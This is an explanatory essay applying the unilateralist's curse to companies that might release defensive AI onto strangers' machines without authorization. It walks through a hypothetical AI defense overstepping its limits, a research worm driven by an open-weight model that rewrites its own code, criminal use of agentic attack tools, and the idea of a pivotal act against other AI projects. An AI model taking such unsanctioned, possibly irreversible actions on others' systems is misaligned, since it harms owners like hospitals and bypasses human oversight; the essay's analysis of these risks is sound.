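# The Unilateralist's Curse and Private Actors Who Deploy Defensive AI Without Authorization

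## What unsanctioned defensive AI is and who could launch it

Defensive AI is an AI system that its operator allows to act against threats as well as detect and report them, for example by patching, blocking, disabling or deleting. Its use is called unsanctioned or vigilante defense when it acts on other people's systems with neither the owners' consent nor legal authority. Private companies now have much of what they would need to launch such a system on their own judgment, and doing so could cause harm even if none of them intends it.

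Suppose a self-spreading AI attack is moving through hospitals, water utilities and small businesses. Twenty companies have each built a defensive AI that could enter strangers' affected machines and shut the attack out. Each company has to estimate whether releasing its AI would do more good than harm, since a release might halt the attack by evening but might also crash working pumps and ventilators. Nineteen companies hold back, but the one with the most optimistic estimate goes ahead, and its software ends up on everyone's machines. This is a unilateralist situation, in which any one member of a group can carry out, or block, something that affects everyone. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for harmful initiatives to happen too often when several well-meaning actors each decide alone, based on an uncertain estimate.

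The attack in this example is a worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to the next. A worm can leave behind a botnet, a collection of infected machines that one operator controls remotely, usually without the owners noticing. The ordinary remedy is a patch, a change to a program that closes the flaw attackers use to get in. A patch can also break other software on the same machine, which is one reason owners test patches before installing them. Both the attack and the defense in the example are AI agents. In a post that New Business reprinted, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes agents as tools that can plan, make decisions and take actions on a user's behalf.

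### Whose systems the defense affects

Much defensive AI operates only on its owner's network. A company might let an agent disconnect its infected laptops or patch its servers overnight, and governments encourage this. The FBI wants organizations to contain AI attacks automatically and keep human sign-off for payments, according to Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a larger planned system, in which agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Individual organizations would still control the agents, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* explains.

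The unilateralist's curse applies only when people other than the decider bear the effects, so it does not arise in these cases. If a company's agent misfires on the company's own network, the company loses the use of its own laptops for a day. If one company in twenty runs such an agent, the nineteen that decline are unaffected. But once the agent acts on machines that other people own, one company's release is enough to expose everyone, even if the other nineteen refuse.

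The boundary of an organization's "own network" is not always clear, though. An FBI alert that JC Post reprinted in *FBI warning* (2026) describes a compromise affecting customers of the backup service ConnectWise Cloud Backup, which led to attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 downstream client accounts. A defensive agent with broad access to a service like that could also disrupt downstream clients without leaving its owner's systems.

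In the opening example, the defender enters machines that belong to third parties, such as a clinic's unpatched server or a home router. If the repair fails, the machine's owner bears the consequences.

Hacking back, which means entering or damaging an attacker's systems in response to an attack, looks easier to justify. But attackers often work from rented or hijacked equipment. In the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the bureau lists internet addresses that it has linked to recent attacks, then advises organizations to investigate an address before even blocking it, because a harmless service may have taken it over since. Deleting files at the other end would call for a good deal more care than that. (The "Super Intelligence" of the title is just AI. A Trump administration order prescribes the term, as Skinner (2026), in *FBI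 issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains.)

A defender could also target another developer's AI project on the grounds that it is dangerous or out of control. The extreme version is a pivotal act, a single large action that would end the danger from other AI projects. People usually imagine it being done with AI. Such an act would affect nearly everyone, whether or not it worked.

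### The Toronto worm

In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto and partner institutions showed that an attack like the one in the example is possible. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness of older worms. They carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws those attacks use has been enough to interrupt them. WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, yet a patch for the flaw it used had been available for months.

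The Toronto worm uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, instead of a fixed set of attacks. The model examines each machine and proposes a way in, then proposes another if the first fails. It is open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, and it fits on a single graphics processor. The worm is designed to run the model on hijacked processors. Because it doesn't need a commercial AI service, no AI company could stop it by refusing requests or closing an account.

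The team ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated servers, workstations and internet-connected devices. On average, it gained administrator-level control of 23.1 of these hosts and launched working copies of itself on 20.4. It took about five days to reach half the network. Only 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but the copies kept retrying machines on which others had failed. The team also tested the worm on three hosts with flaws that had become public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. Given the published information about those flaws, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Owners who take weeks to install a patch would be exposed for most of that time.

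The worm does its computing on victims' machines, so a defender who struck "the attacker's hardware" would hit somebody the attacker had already harmed. Cleaning only some of the infected machines is not enough, since surviving copies can reinfect them. This is probably the best argument for entering other people's systems, because a company that cleans only its own network may be reinfected from a neighbor's network that has not been cleaned. But the countermeasures that Guan and colleagues recommend are mostly ones owners can take on their own systems, such as patching faster, dividing networks into small segments, and using AI to search for weaknesses.

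The test network was also very easy to attack. Every host had at least one planted flaw, none ran antivirus software or active defenses, and every host could reach every other. In the main runs, the worm used a language model running on a shared pool of processors, so it did not have to install its own copy. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the worm appear to spread faster. In separate tests, it succeeded in installing its own copy in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

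Outside experts raised the same points. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, said in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that the work was at best a laboratory proof of concept in a "target-rich" setting, and that even basic monitoring could flag some of the worm's activity. Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University called the claim that the worm could target almost any device "technically correct and emotionally misleading". Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security-testing firm Dvuln, told Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, that such a worm has to move large model files, which defenders could notice, though he expects this to get harder as models get smaller. Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning was more alarmed, because the worm can try any flaw it finds, not just one.

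These critics do not dispute that the mechanism works, but they question how well it would work where vulnerable machines are scattered among hardened ones and someone is watching. The Toronto team did not design the experiment to measure that.

### AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

Official accounts of real attacks changed quickly during the autumn. On September 22, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, the NCSC warned in its annual review of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents to come, but experts had still not seen a matching increase in exploitation, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported that it had observed "a marked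 rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

That November 24 report, which Martin (2026) covers in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attributes the rise to agent software built for red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to test it. Criminals now run it without permission, on cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The most prominent such program is ARTEX. The NCSC found these tools fast, exhaustive and cheap. It also found that they exploit no new kinds of weakness, that they are noisy and so easy to detect for now, and that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

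American agencies describe much the same thing. According to the FBI alert in JC Post, attackers have used ARTEX since at least August 2026, and some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. One campaign against South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. In its December announcement, the FBI called ARTEX one example of a broader shift toward largely automated attacks, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has responded to "numerous" incidents involving automated AI tools, as Skinner reports.

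These attacks do not spread by themselves as a worm does. People still pick the targets and supervise the runs, so the opening example remains hypothetical in that respect. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that the FBI's December announcement named no victims and gave no count of incidents.

The objection that the Toronto targets were too easy is now somewhat weaker, however. On December 1 the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a simulated network in which, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, nobody had planted a flaw. This suggests that the best models no longer need planted flaws to break in, but the test was also a simulation, and it is little evidence of what a small model on one stolen processor could do.

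### Who could launch a defense, and when

Probably more than twenty companies could launch an unsanctioned defensive AI. The big AI developers clearly can. Martin reports that in security tests over the summer, models built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real systems, mostly by simple methods such as logging in with exposed credentials. Smaller players have tools as well. ThreatRoundup reports that 8,427 control consoles for ARTEX, a tool for breaking into systems, were visible on the internet between June 1 and November 24, and that 7,596 of them first appeared after ARTEX had disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8. Some belong to researchers and authorized testers. ARTEX is not a defensive AI, but a defender who wants to repair a stranger's machine without asking also has to break in.

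The Toronto results give grounds for worrying that a rashly launched defensive AI could damage the machines it tries to repair. Malformed attack code caused two thirds of the worm's failed attempts to take over a machine. An attacker can try again after such a failure, but a defender who runs malformed code on a hospital's server may cause the outage that the defense was supposed to prevent. The worm also modified its own code several times after a failed attempt, which is why Guan and colleagues placed all their containment controls outside the machines it could reach. A company that released a defensive agent onto the open internet would have no such containment. Martin reports that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, considers autonomous AI defense too immature to rely on yet. The agency recommends human oversight and technically enforced controls for higher-risk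 uses, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

The opposite worry is that an authorized response will come too late. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Chismon quotes security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical and all defensive problems are political. Unlike an attacker, a defender usually needs other people's agreement as well as a method that works, and getting agreement takes time. Launching without authorization skips that step. How much the delay matters depends on the attack. The Toronto worm needed about five days to reach half of its network, longer than worms that replay fixed attacks, though Guan and colleagues expect this time to shrink as models and hardware improve. An authority that can convene within a day could still do a great deal against a worm that slow. Against the three-hour intrusions in the FBI's alert,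 its response would come after the attacker already had privileged access.

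## The mathematical model of the curse, applied to defenders

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the curse and gave it a simple probability model in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles into the air. A single optimistic nation can affect everyone by acting, as can a single optimistic company among the twenty with defensive AIs. Applied to those companies, the model gives the probability that at least one launches its AI when it should not.

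### How the model works

Let V be the true value of launching the defense, counted across everyone it affects. V is positive if the launch would do more good than harm. In the model, V is the same whichever company launches, and no company knows it. Each company makes an estimate, which equals V plus a random error, d. The estimates are too high as often as they are too low. The errors are independent, so knowing one company's error would not help anyone predict another's. Each company is a naive actor, meaning it launches whenever its own estimate is above zero.

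Now suppose that V is negative, so every company should hold back. A company launches wrongly only if its error is big enough to lift its estimate above zero, which requires d to be greater than −V. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, then a company correctly holds back with probability F(−V) and wrongly launches with probability 1 − F(−V). The launch is avoided only if all N companies hold back. Because the errors are independent, the probability of that is F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. The probability P that at least one company launches is therefore:

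P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Bostrom and colleagues model the errors with a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. If V is −1, the harm from a launch is about as large as a typical error in estimating it. A company then launches only if it overestimates V by more than one standard deviation, which happens 15.9% of the time. The table shows how the chance of a launch changes as more companies gain the ability to launch, both for this harmful defense and for an equally beneficial one.

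| Companies able to launch | Chance that someone launches a harmful defense (V = −1) | Chance that someone launches a beneficial defense (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 82.2% | over 99.99% |
| 20 | 96.8% | over 99.99% |

The companies in the bottom row are as careful as those in the top row. Each still makes the right decision about five times in six, and the harmful launch becomes nearly certain only because more companies could make the mistake. Even quite reliable actors face this problem. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on groups that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, shows that ten organizations that each judge correctly 90% of the time have only about a 35% chance of all avoiding a mistake. If internal and external criticism together cut each organization's error rate from 10% to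 3%, that chance would rise to about 74%.

The right-hand column shows the benefit of letting companies act alone. A beneficial defense goes unused only if every company underestimates it, which almost never happens with twenty companies. Lone action can therefore be beneficial in the model, but twenty companies acting freely will launch nearly everything, good or bad. Suppose half of all proposed defenses have a value of +1 and half have a value of −1. If one company makes every decision, the average gain per proposal is about 0.34. If any of twenty may launch, the gain falls to about 0.02. Letting any of the twenty launch would beat relying on one company's judgment only if more than about 84% of the proposals were good.

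The chance of a wrongful launch also depends on how harmful the launch would be. With twenty companies, it falls to 37% if V is −2 and to under 3% if V is −3, because few companies would mistake such a harmful launch for a beneficial one. On these assumptions, the curse mostly produces moderately harmful launches. That is reassuring only if companies estimate the value of very harmful launches as accurately as that of mildly harmful ones. If their errors are twice as large for a launch with a value of −2, that launch is as likely as the −1 launch in the table.

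The rule that more actors mean more risk has one exception. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier draft of the paper, proves that P climbs toward 100% as N grows unless errors have an upper limit and V is negative by more than that limit. If testing guaranteed that no company could overestimate a defense by more than a certain amount, any defense whose net harm exceeded that amount would stay unlaunched, however many companies had the means to launch it.

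### What the curse does and does not require

All of the companies in the model want what is best for everyone, and they disagree only about whether this launch would achieve it. Their estimates are also unbiased, because the errors are symmetric around the true value. The tendency toward too many launches appears only in the group as a whole. This makes the curse hard to notice from inside a company, which could review its motives and methods, find nothing wrong, and still have made the largest error.

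Auctions have the same structure. When bidders estimate what an object is worth and the highest bid wins, the winner has probably overestimated its value and paid too much, which economists call the winner's curse. The more bidders there are, the larger the biggest overestimate tends to be. Among five companies, the most optimistic overestimates V by 1.16 standard deviations on average, and among twenty, by 1.87. If V is −1, the most optimistic of the twenty will therefore, on average, estimate the launch's value at almost +0.9. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a bidder wants a bargain for herself, while the unilateralist aims at the common good. Another difference is that the winner of an auction pays for her own mistake and so has a reason to bid lower next time, whereas most of the harm from a bad defensive launch falls on other people.

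The curse also contrasts with the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which shows that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that the voters vote independently and each is more likely than not to be right. Averages of independent estimates improve in a similar way. If the twenty companies averaged their estimates of a launch with a value of −1, the average would be above zero only about four times in a million. When each company decides alone, at least one launches 97% of the time, because the outcome depends only on the highest estimate.

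Launches that owners can undo still cause a milder version of the problem, because someone has to undo them and harm may occur before anyone notices. For example, a company can often withdraw a faulty patch, but by then a hospital's pumps may have been down for hours.

The same arithmetic applies to the spoiler problem, in which any one party can block a beneficial action. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with the Norse god Baldr. The goddess of the underworld agreed to release him if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused, so he stayed there. If all twenty companies had to approve a defense with a value of +1, each would wrongly object 15.9% of the time, and at least one would block it 96.8% of the time. Requiring unanimous approval instead of letting any company launch alone would therefore replace one near-certain mistake with another.

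### Defenders who make the same errors

Independence is probably the assumption that fits AI defenders worst, because many of them use the same AI. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), in June about 50 organizations were using a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their software for flaws, and the company was extending access to about 150 more. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes Anthropic's October offer of its most capable models to any security team that passes its vetting. These programs are for authorized security work, but they suggest that many of the companies able to launch a defense could consult the same model about whether a launch was safe.

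In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that two organizations with separate staff, management and funding can still share blind spots if they license the same model. Ghanem adds that independence was hard to achieve even without AI, because some problems are difficult for everyone. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programs written separately to a common specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

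Several studies have measured how far the errors of different language models overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli estimates the number of independent opinions in a group as n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With r at 0.39, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI product labeling, reports correlations of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Using models from different suppliers therefore helps, but only modestly. Better models may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated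 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors.

Deciding whether to launch mostly requires forecasting, and models' forecasting errors seem to overlap even more. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 questions from the prediction site Metaculus to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison with humans is shaky because the human figures come from other research. Some of the correlation also comes from surprises that no forecaster could have predicted, which push everyone's errors in the same direction. Such surprises would affect defenders too. If hospital pumps depend on obscure software that none of the twenty companies knows about, all of them will overestimate the value of a defense that disables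 it.

If every company made exactly the same error, the chance of a wrongful launch would stay at 15.9% however many companies there were. Partial overlap still leaves much of the added risk. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of companies, the chance that at least one of twenty launches is about 65%. With Spiro's correlation of 0.77, it is about 45%. By Kohli's formula, twenty companies with that correlation are equivalent to only 1.3 independent opinions, yet they are nearly three times as likely to produce a wrongful launch as a single company. This is because the formula measures the information in the group's average, while a launch depends on the highest estimate, and fairly small differences between companies are enough to push one estimate above the launch threshold.

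Shared errors also make the group's agreement less informative. If nineteen companies hold back after consulting the same model, a twentieth can reasonably count them as one or two skeptics. If the shared model is too optimistic, the companies will tend to launch together.

### Several launches at once

The model considers only whether anyone launches, so it ignores the effects of any further launches. If twenty companies each have a 15.9% chance of launching, the expected number of launches is 3.2, whether or not their errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, there is an 85% chance of at least two launches.

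More companies would launch a beneficial defense. When V is +1, about 17 of the 20 would judge it worth launching. Unless they can see that someone else has already acted, several AIs might repair a clinic's server at once, and each could mistake the others' changes for an intrusion and reverse them. Bostrom and colleagues mention a possible tug-of-war between actors who disagree, but here the companies that launch agree and fail to coordinate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats such miscoordination as a category of failure separate from conflict. This risk weakens the case for acting alone where that case looked strongest, since a defense that would help if one company launched it could do harm if 17 did.

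### Differences between launchers

The value of releasing software that enters strangers' machines depends on who releases it, whereas Bostrom and colleagues assume that an initiative's value is the same whoever carries it out. The Toronto worm often failed because its attack code was malformed, and a careful company's agent would presumably write malformed code less often than a careless company's.

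Differences in judgment can make the curse worse because, as the essay on digital minds advocacy explains, actors with poor judgment are more likely both to launch by mistake and to carry out the launch badly. Suppose that nine companies estimate V with half the usual error and a tenth company estimates it with double the usual error. If V is −1, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the nine careful companies launches and a 31% chance that the careless one does. Differences in appetite for risk have a similar effect. The number of companies that could launch may therefore matter less than how careless or risk-seeking the worst of them is.

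However, a company may be the most optimistic because its defensive AI really is better than the others. In that case, its high estimate is partly correct, and the reluctance of nineteen companies with worse tools is weak evidence against that estimate. But a company that greatly overestimates an ordinary tool would also believe that its tool is better.

Such beliefs can also create a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals competing to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), where each thinks itself safer than the other. In this model, the more an actor fears catastrophe, the sooner it is willing to move. The paper presents this as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, although fear of harm has the opposite effect in the original model, where it lowers a company's estimate and so discourages a launch.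 With rivals, a company worried about a clumsy defense crashing hospital equipment might launch its own before a competitor can.

### Commercial motives and other biases

Real companies also have something to gain or lose. A security firm that stopped a worm would get a lot of publicity, and its staff may overrate a tool they spent years building. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some actors lack the means to carry out an initiative because they decided earlier that it was a bad idea and stopped preparing for it. So the firms that own a defensive AI capable of entering other people's machines are likely to be those that liked the idea from the start.

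A modest bias has a large effect. If every company overestimates V by half a standard deviation on top of its random error, the chance that a single company launches a defense with a value of −1 rises from 16% to about 31%. With five companies, the chance that at least one launches it rises from 58% to 84%. Strictly speaking, this extra risk is separate from the curse, because the bias would cause more mistakes even if there were only one company.

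Self-interest can also discourage a launch. Entering someone else's computer without permission is a crime in many countries, and a company that broke a hospital's network could expect lawsuits. If such fears made every company act as though V were half a standard deviation lower, each would wrongly launch only 7% of the time. With twenty companies, the chance that at least one launches would still be 75%. The 2013 draft argues more generally that caution delays the effect, but that as long as large errors remain possible, a large enough group of actors will eventually produce one.

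### Lone dissenters who were right

The main objection to the argument is that a good deal of what we now count as progress came from people who acted against the wishes of nearly everyone around them. In the 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues concede that their advice could be taken to mean that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes around the Sun. They call this embarrassing. The 2016 paper omits the Galileo example but keeps that of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to them presumably thought that they should stay secret.

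A post on the forum LessWrong, *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, takes the objection further. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm in 1983. The post argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to their friends to lawsuits and prison, and that adding a general rule against acting alone would slow progress in most fields. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, it says people should argue from the specific harms they expect.

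Among other replies, Bostrom and colleagues argue that history may mislead us because successful mavericks are more memorable than failed ones. Their example of a failure is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting, expecting little harm. The rabbits became the country's most hated pest. Bostrom and colleagues also argue that the verdict on Ellsberg depends on who counts as part of the group. Officials with security clearances might have voted against the leak, but the wider public might have voted for it. For a defensive AI, the equivalent would be to consult the hospitals and router owners as well as the twenty companies.

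Their most important reply is that the curse can be real even if lone action has done more good than harm overall. If people used to be far too deferential, a tendency toward too much lone action would have pushed them closer to the right amount. The 2013 draft also considers luck. Perhaps humanity in effect made one large bet on science and innovation, and it paid off. If luck is the explanation, people should now correct for the curse, but if the curse was offsetting too much conformity, correcting only for the curse could make things worse. Their principle of conformity, under which actors should become less ready to act alone, therefore applies most clearly where there isn't already strong pressure to conform.

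I don't expect the famous examples to help much in deciding about defensive AI. Tubman and Schindler opposed institutions with monstrous aims, so they were not in a group of well-meaning actors who disagreed about the facts. A commenter on the LessWrong post says much the same of Galileo and the Pentagon Papers. Petrov prevented an escalation by declining to act on an alarm, which is nearly the opposite of launching a defense. The point about existing pressure against acting alone is better. Companies that face criminal charges for entering strangers' machines are not naive actors, and the percentages in the table overstate how often they would launch. But the table also shows how much deterrence is needed, because all twenty actors have to be deterred.

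Stuart Armstrong, another Oxford researcher, helps show where the model matters in his reply to the 2016 paper, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016). He accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often control the curse without anyone having to reason about it. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually send it on for further study, even if the optimism is misplaced, because later testing is meant to catch the danger. Similarly, entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, and society benefits from the few that work.

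Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three. Rare disasters leave little data, so people have to rely on theoretical models, and their estimates vary more. In the formula, these larger errors raise the chance of a wrongful launch. Armstrong also singles out large technology companies, which can release a product to a huge number of people at once.

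Defensive AI fits this description only in part. The activity is regulated, since laws against unauthorized access already cover an unsanctioned launch, but it has nothing like the drug researcher's later stages of testing. Once a company releases its agent onto other people's machines, no one reviews the company's estimate before the agent takes effect, and prosecutors can act only afterward.

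## Acting at once compared with waiting for a vote

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity as a remedy for the curse. Each well-meaning actor who could launch or block an initiative alone should become less willing to do so, just enough that, if all did the same, the group would on average launch neither too much nor too little. A company can follow the principle without changing its mind about the defense. It can share information with the other companies, adjust its own estimate of the defense's value to account for the curse, or leave the decision to the group. Adjusting an estimate takes no time, but a spreading attack may not leave enough time for the other two.

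### Sharing information

In the model, sharing information works best. If five companies average their estimates of a defense with a value of −1, the average is above zero only 1.3% of the time. If each decides alone, there is a 57.8% chance that at least one launches it. Armstrong points out that international negotiations already do some of this, because governments exchange information and estimates as they work toward an agreement.

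Bostrom and colleagues list several obstacles. Communication takes time, the companies may not know who the others are, and the information may itself be dangerous. A defensive AI must exploit a flaw to enter strangers' machines, and a company that describes the flaw to nineteen others gives attackers nineteen more places to steal it from. People also often still disagree after seeing all the same facts.

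Companies may not report their findings honestly, either. Li and Xu's *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* models a proposer who needs another party's consent, tests the project, and can then misreport the result without penalty. If several results would lead her to go ahead, she will always report the most persuasive one, so the other party learns nothing from the details. Her best test has only two outcomes, one that leads her to propose the project and one that leads her to drop it. If several parties must consent, she has to design the test for the one least likely to agree. A security firm seeking approval for its defensive AI might therefore do better to commit to a pass mark in advance than to present detailed scores afterward. Li and Xu assume that the parties want different things, so their result applies here to the extent that commercial interests are involved.

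### Correcting one's own estimate

A company that cannot consult anyone can still consider when its decision would matter. Its launch makes a difference only if no other company launches, and in that case every other company has judged the defense not worth launching. So the company should value the defense as if it knew that its own estimate was the highest. Sensible bidders at auctions reason the same way when they bid less than they think an object is worth.

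Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the correction should be. They keep the model's normal, independent errors and assume that V is also normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Every company knows these distributions and the number of companies, and launches only if its estimate is above the same threshold, T. At the best value of T, a company that had an estimate of exactly T and learned that all the others were below T would expect the launch to have a value of 0. The best T is 0 for a single company, 0.54 for two and about 1 for four. The formula in the 2013 draft gives about 1.8 for twenty.

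With twenty companies and the corrected threshold of 1.8, the chance that someone launches a defense with a value of −1 falls from 96.8% to about 5%. A defense with a value of +1 still goes ahead about 99% of the time. Each company has a 21% chance of estimating the good defense at more than 1.8 but only about a 0.3% chance of estimating the bad one that high, so an estimate above 1.8 is strong evidence that the defense is good.

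That last step depends on how the errors are distributed. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026), in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*, study groups in which a decision needs a given number of approvals. If one approval is enough, the highest estimate decides. With normal errors, the highest estimate becomes a reliable guide as the group grows, as long as the threshold is right. Logistic errors also follow a bell-shaped curve but produce more extreme values. The highest estimate then never becomes reliable, because even a very high one could easily be the result of a very large error. The middle estimate, which decides a majority vote, becomes reliable in both cases. A company that has misunderstood how a hospital's pumps work could be wrong by far more than a normal distribution makes likely, so the 5% figure is probably too low for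 real launches.

The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse affects only naive actors, and that rational ones would allow for it. Its model gives actors cruder information, with each one's evidence either favorable or unfavorable. Suppose there are fifteen companies, and each one's evidence is right 75% of the time. If a company with favorable evidence assumes that the other fourteen all have unfavorable evidence, it should put the chance that the defense is good at less than one in a million, and hold back. But if every company reasons this way, none will launch, whatever its evidence. A company then learns nothing from the others' inaction and should go back to trusting its own evidence.

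Companies can escape this circle by launching only some of the time when their evidence is favorable, about 15% of the time in this example. If the defense is harmful, at least one company then launches it 43% of the time, compared with 99% if all fifteen are naive. If the defense is beneficial, no company launches it 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time. These companies do much worse than those using a threshold because they cannot tell strong evidence from weak and can only hold back at random.

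It is unclear whether real companies would make either correction. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports the results of a bidding experiment by Holt and Sherman. When winning was bad news about an object's value, the average bid was 3.78. Fully rational bidders would have bid about 3.0, and bidders who ignored the bad news would have bid 3.56. When winning was not bad news, the average bid was 2.03, close to the rational bid of 2. So the participants could bid sensibly, but on average they did not account for what winning implied. *Rational Unilateralists* cites more encouraging evidence from US federal auctions, where firms bid quite rationally. But those firms had their own money at stake, and a company considering a defensive launch will probably have had no practice with such decisions.

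### Voting rules for five companies

Companies that leave the decision to the group can keep their own opinions about the defense, an approach Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Many rules would remove the group's bias, even letting the tallest person decide, because there would be only one decision-maker. Obeying existing laws can also work, but if the laws differ between countries, the most permissive country decides for everyone, and governments face the same curse. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote among the actors able to launch, which in effect follows the middle estimate, so one wild overestimate cannot decide the outcome.

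The table compares possible rules for five companies that vote honestly on their own independent estimates. As before, each company approves a harmful defense 15.9% of the time and a beneficial one 84.1% of the time. The chance of a wrongful launch under majority vote is the sum of the chances of exactly three (2.83%), four (0.27%) and five (0.01%) mistaken approvals. The last column assumes that half of proposed defenses have a value of +1 and half a value of −1.

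| Approvals needed | Harmful defense launched (V = −1) | Beneficial defense launched (V = +1) | Average gain per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (lone action) | 57.8% | 99.99% | 0.21 |
| 2 of 5 | 18.1% | 99.7% | 0.41 |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 3.1% | 96.9% | 0.47 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.3% | 81.9% | 0.41 |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 0.01% | 42.2% | 0.21 |

Requiring a second approval produces most of the improvement, because it prevents more than two thirds of wrongful launches and blocks almost no good ones. Requiring a third still helps. Each additional approval after that blocks more good launches than bad ones, and requiring unanimity does no better than letting any company launch alone.

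In the bottom row, which shows the spoiler problem, five companies together block a beneficial defense more than half the time. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which an organization behaves roughly like its most cautious member if it requires unanimity and roughly like its boldest if any member can approve a project.

Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. Many vetoes presumably serve national interests, but Bostrom and colleagues think others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. When the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would hinder peace talks. Outsiders have difficulty telling the two kinds of veto apart. A veto over defensive AI would raise the same doubt, since a security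 firm might block a rival's product and cite the risk to hospitals.

Requiring broad support can also delay a decision. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2024) models a committee of two factions that must both approve a project, when neither knows at first which of them it will hurt. The committee always waits at least as long as it should, and sometimes longer. Hospitals and router owners asked to approve a defense would be in a similar position, because each would want to know whose machines were likely to break.

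A group can protect an exposed minority without requiring unanimity. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024) cites work by Bouton and colleagues, who argue that majority rule with veto power is better than unanimity when some members have private reasons to oppose a proposal. Under such a rule, a member with ordinary doubts can vote no without stopping the launch, and a hospital that expects its ventilators to fail can still veto it.

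### Voting strategically

In the table, companies vote according to their own estimates, but a company that cares only about the result might not. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies this problem in juries. If a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote matters only when all the other jurors vote to convict. She may conclude that, in that case, the others must have seen strong evidence of guilt, and vote to convict despite her own doubts. If all the jurors reason this way, none of them provides much protection against a wrongful conviction. Feddersen and Pesendorfer find that requiring unanimity can make it likely both that innocent defendants are convicted and that guilty ones are acquitted.

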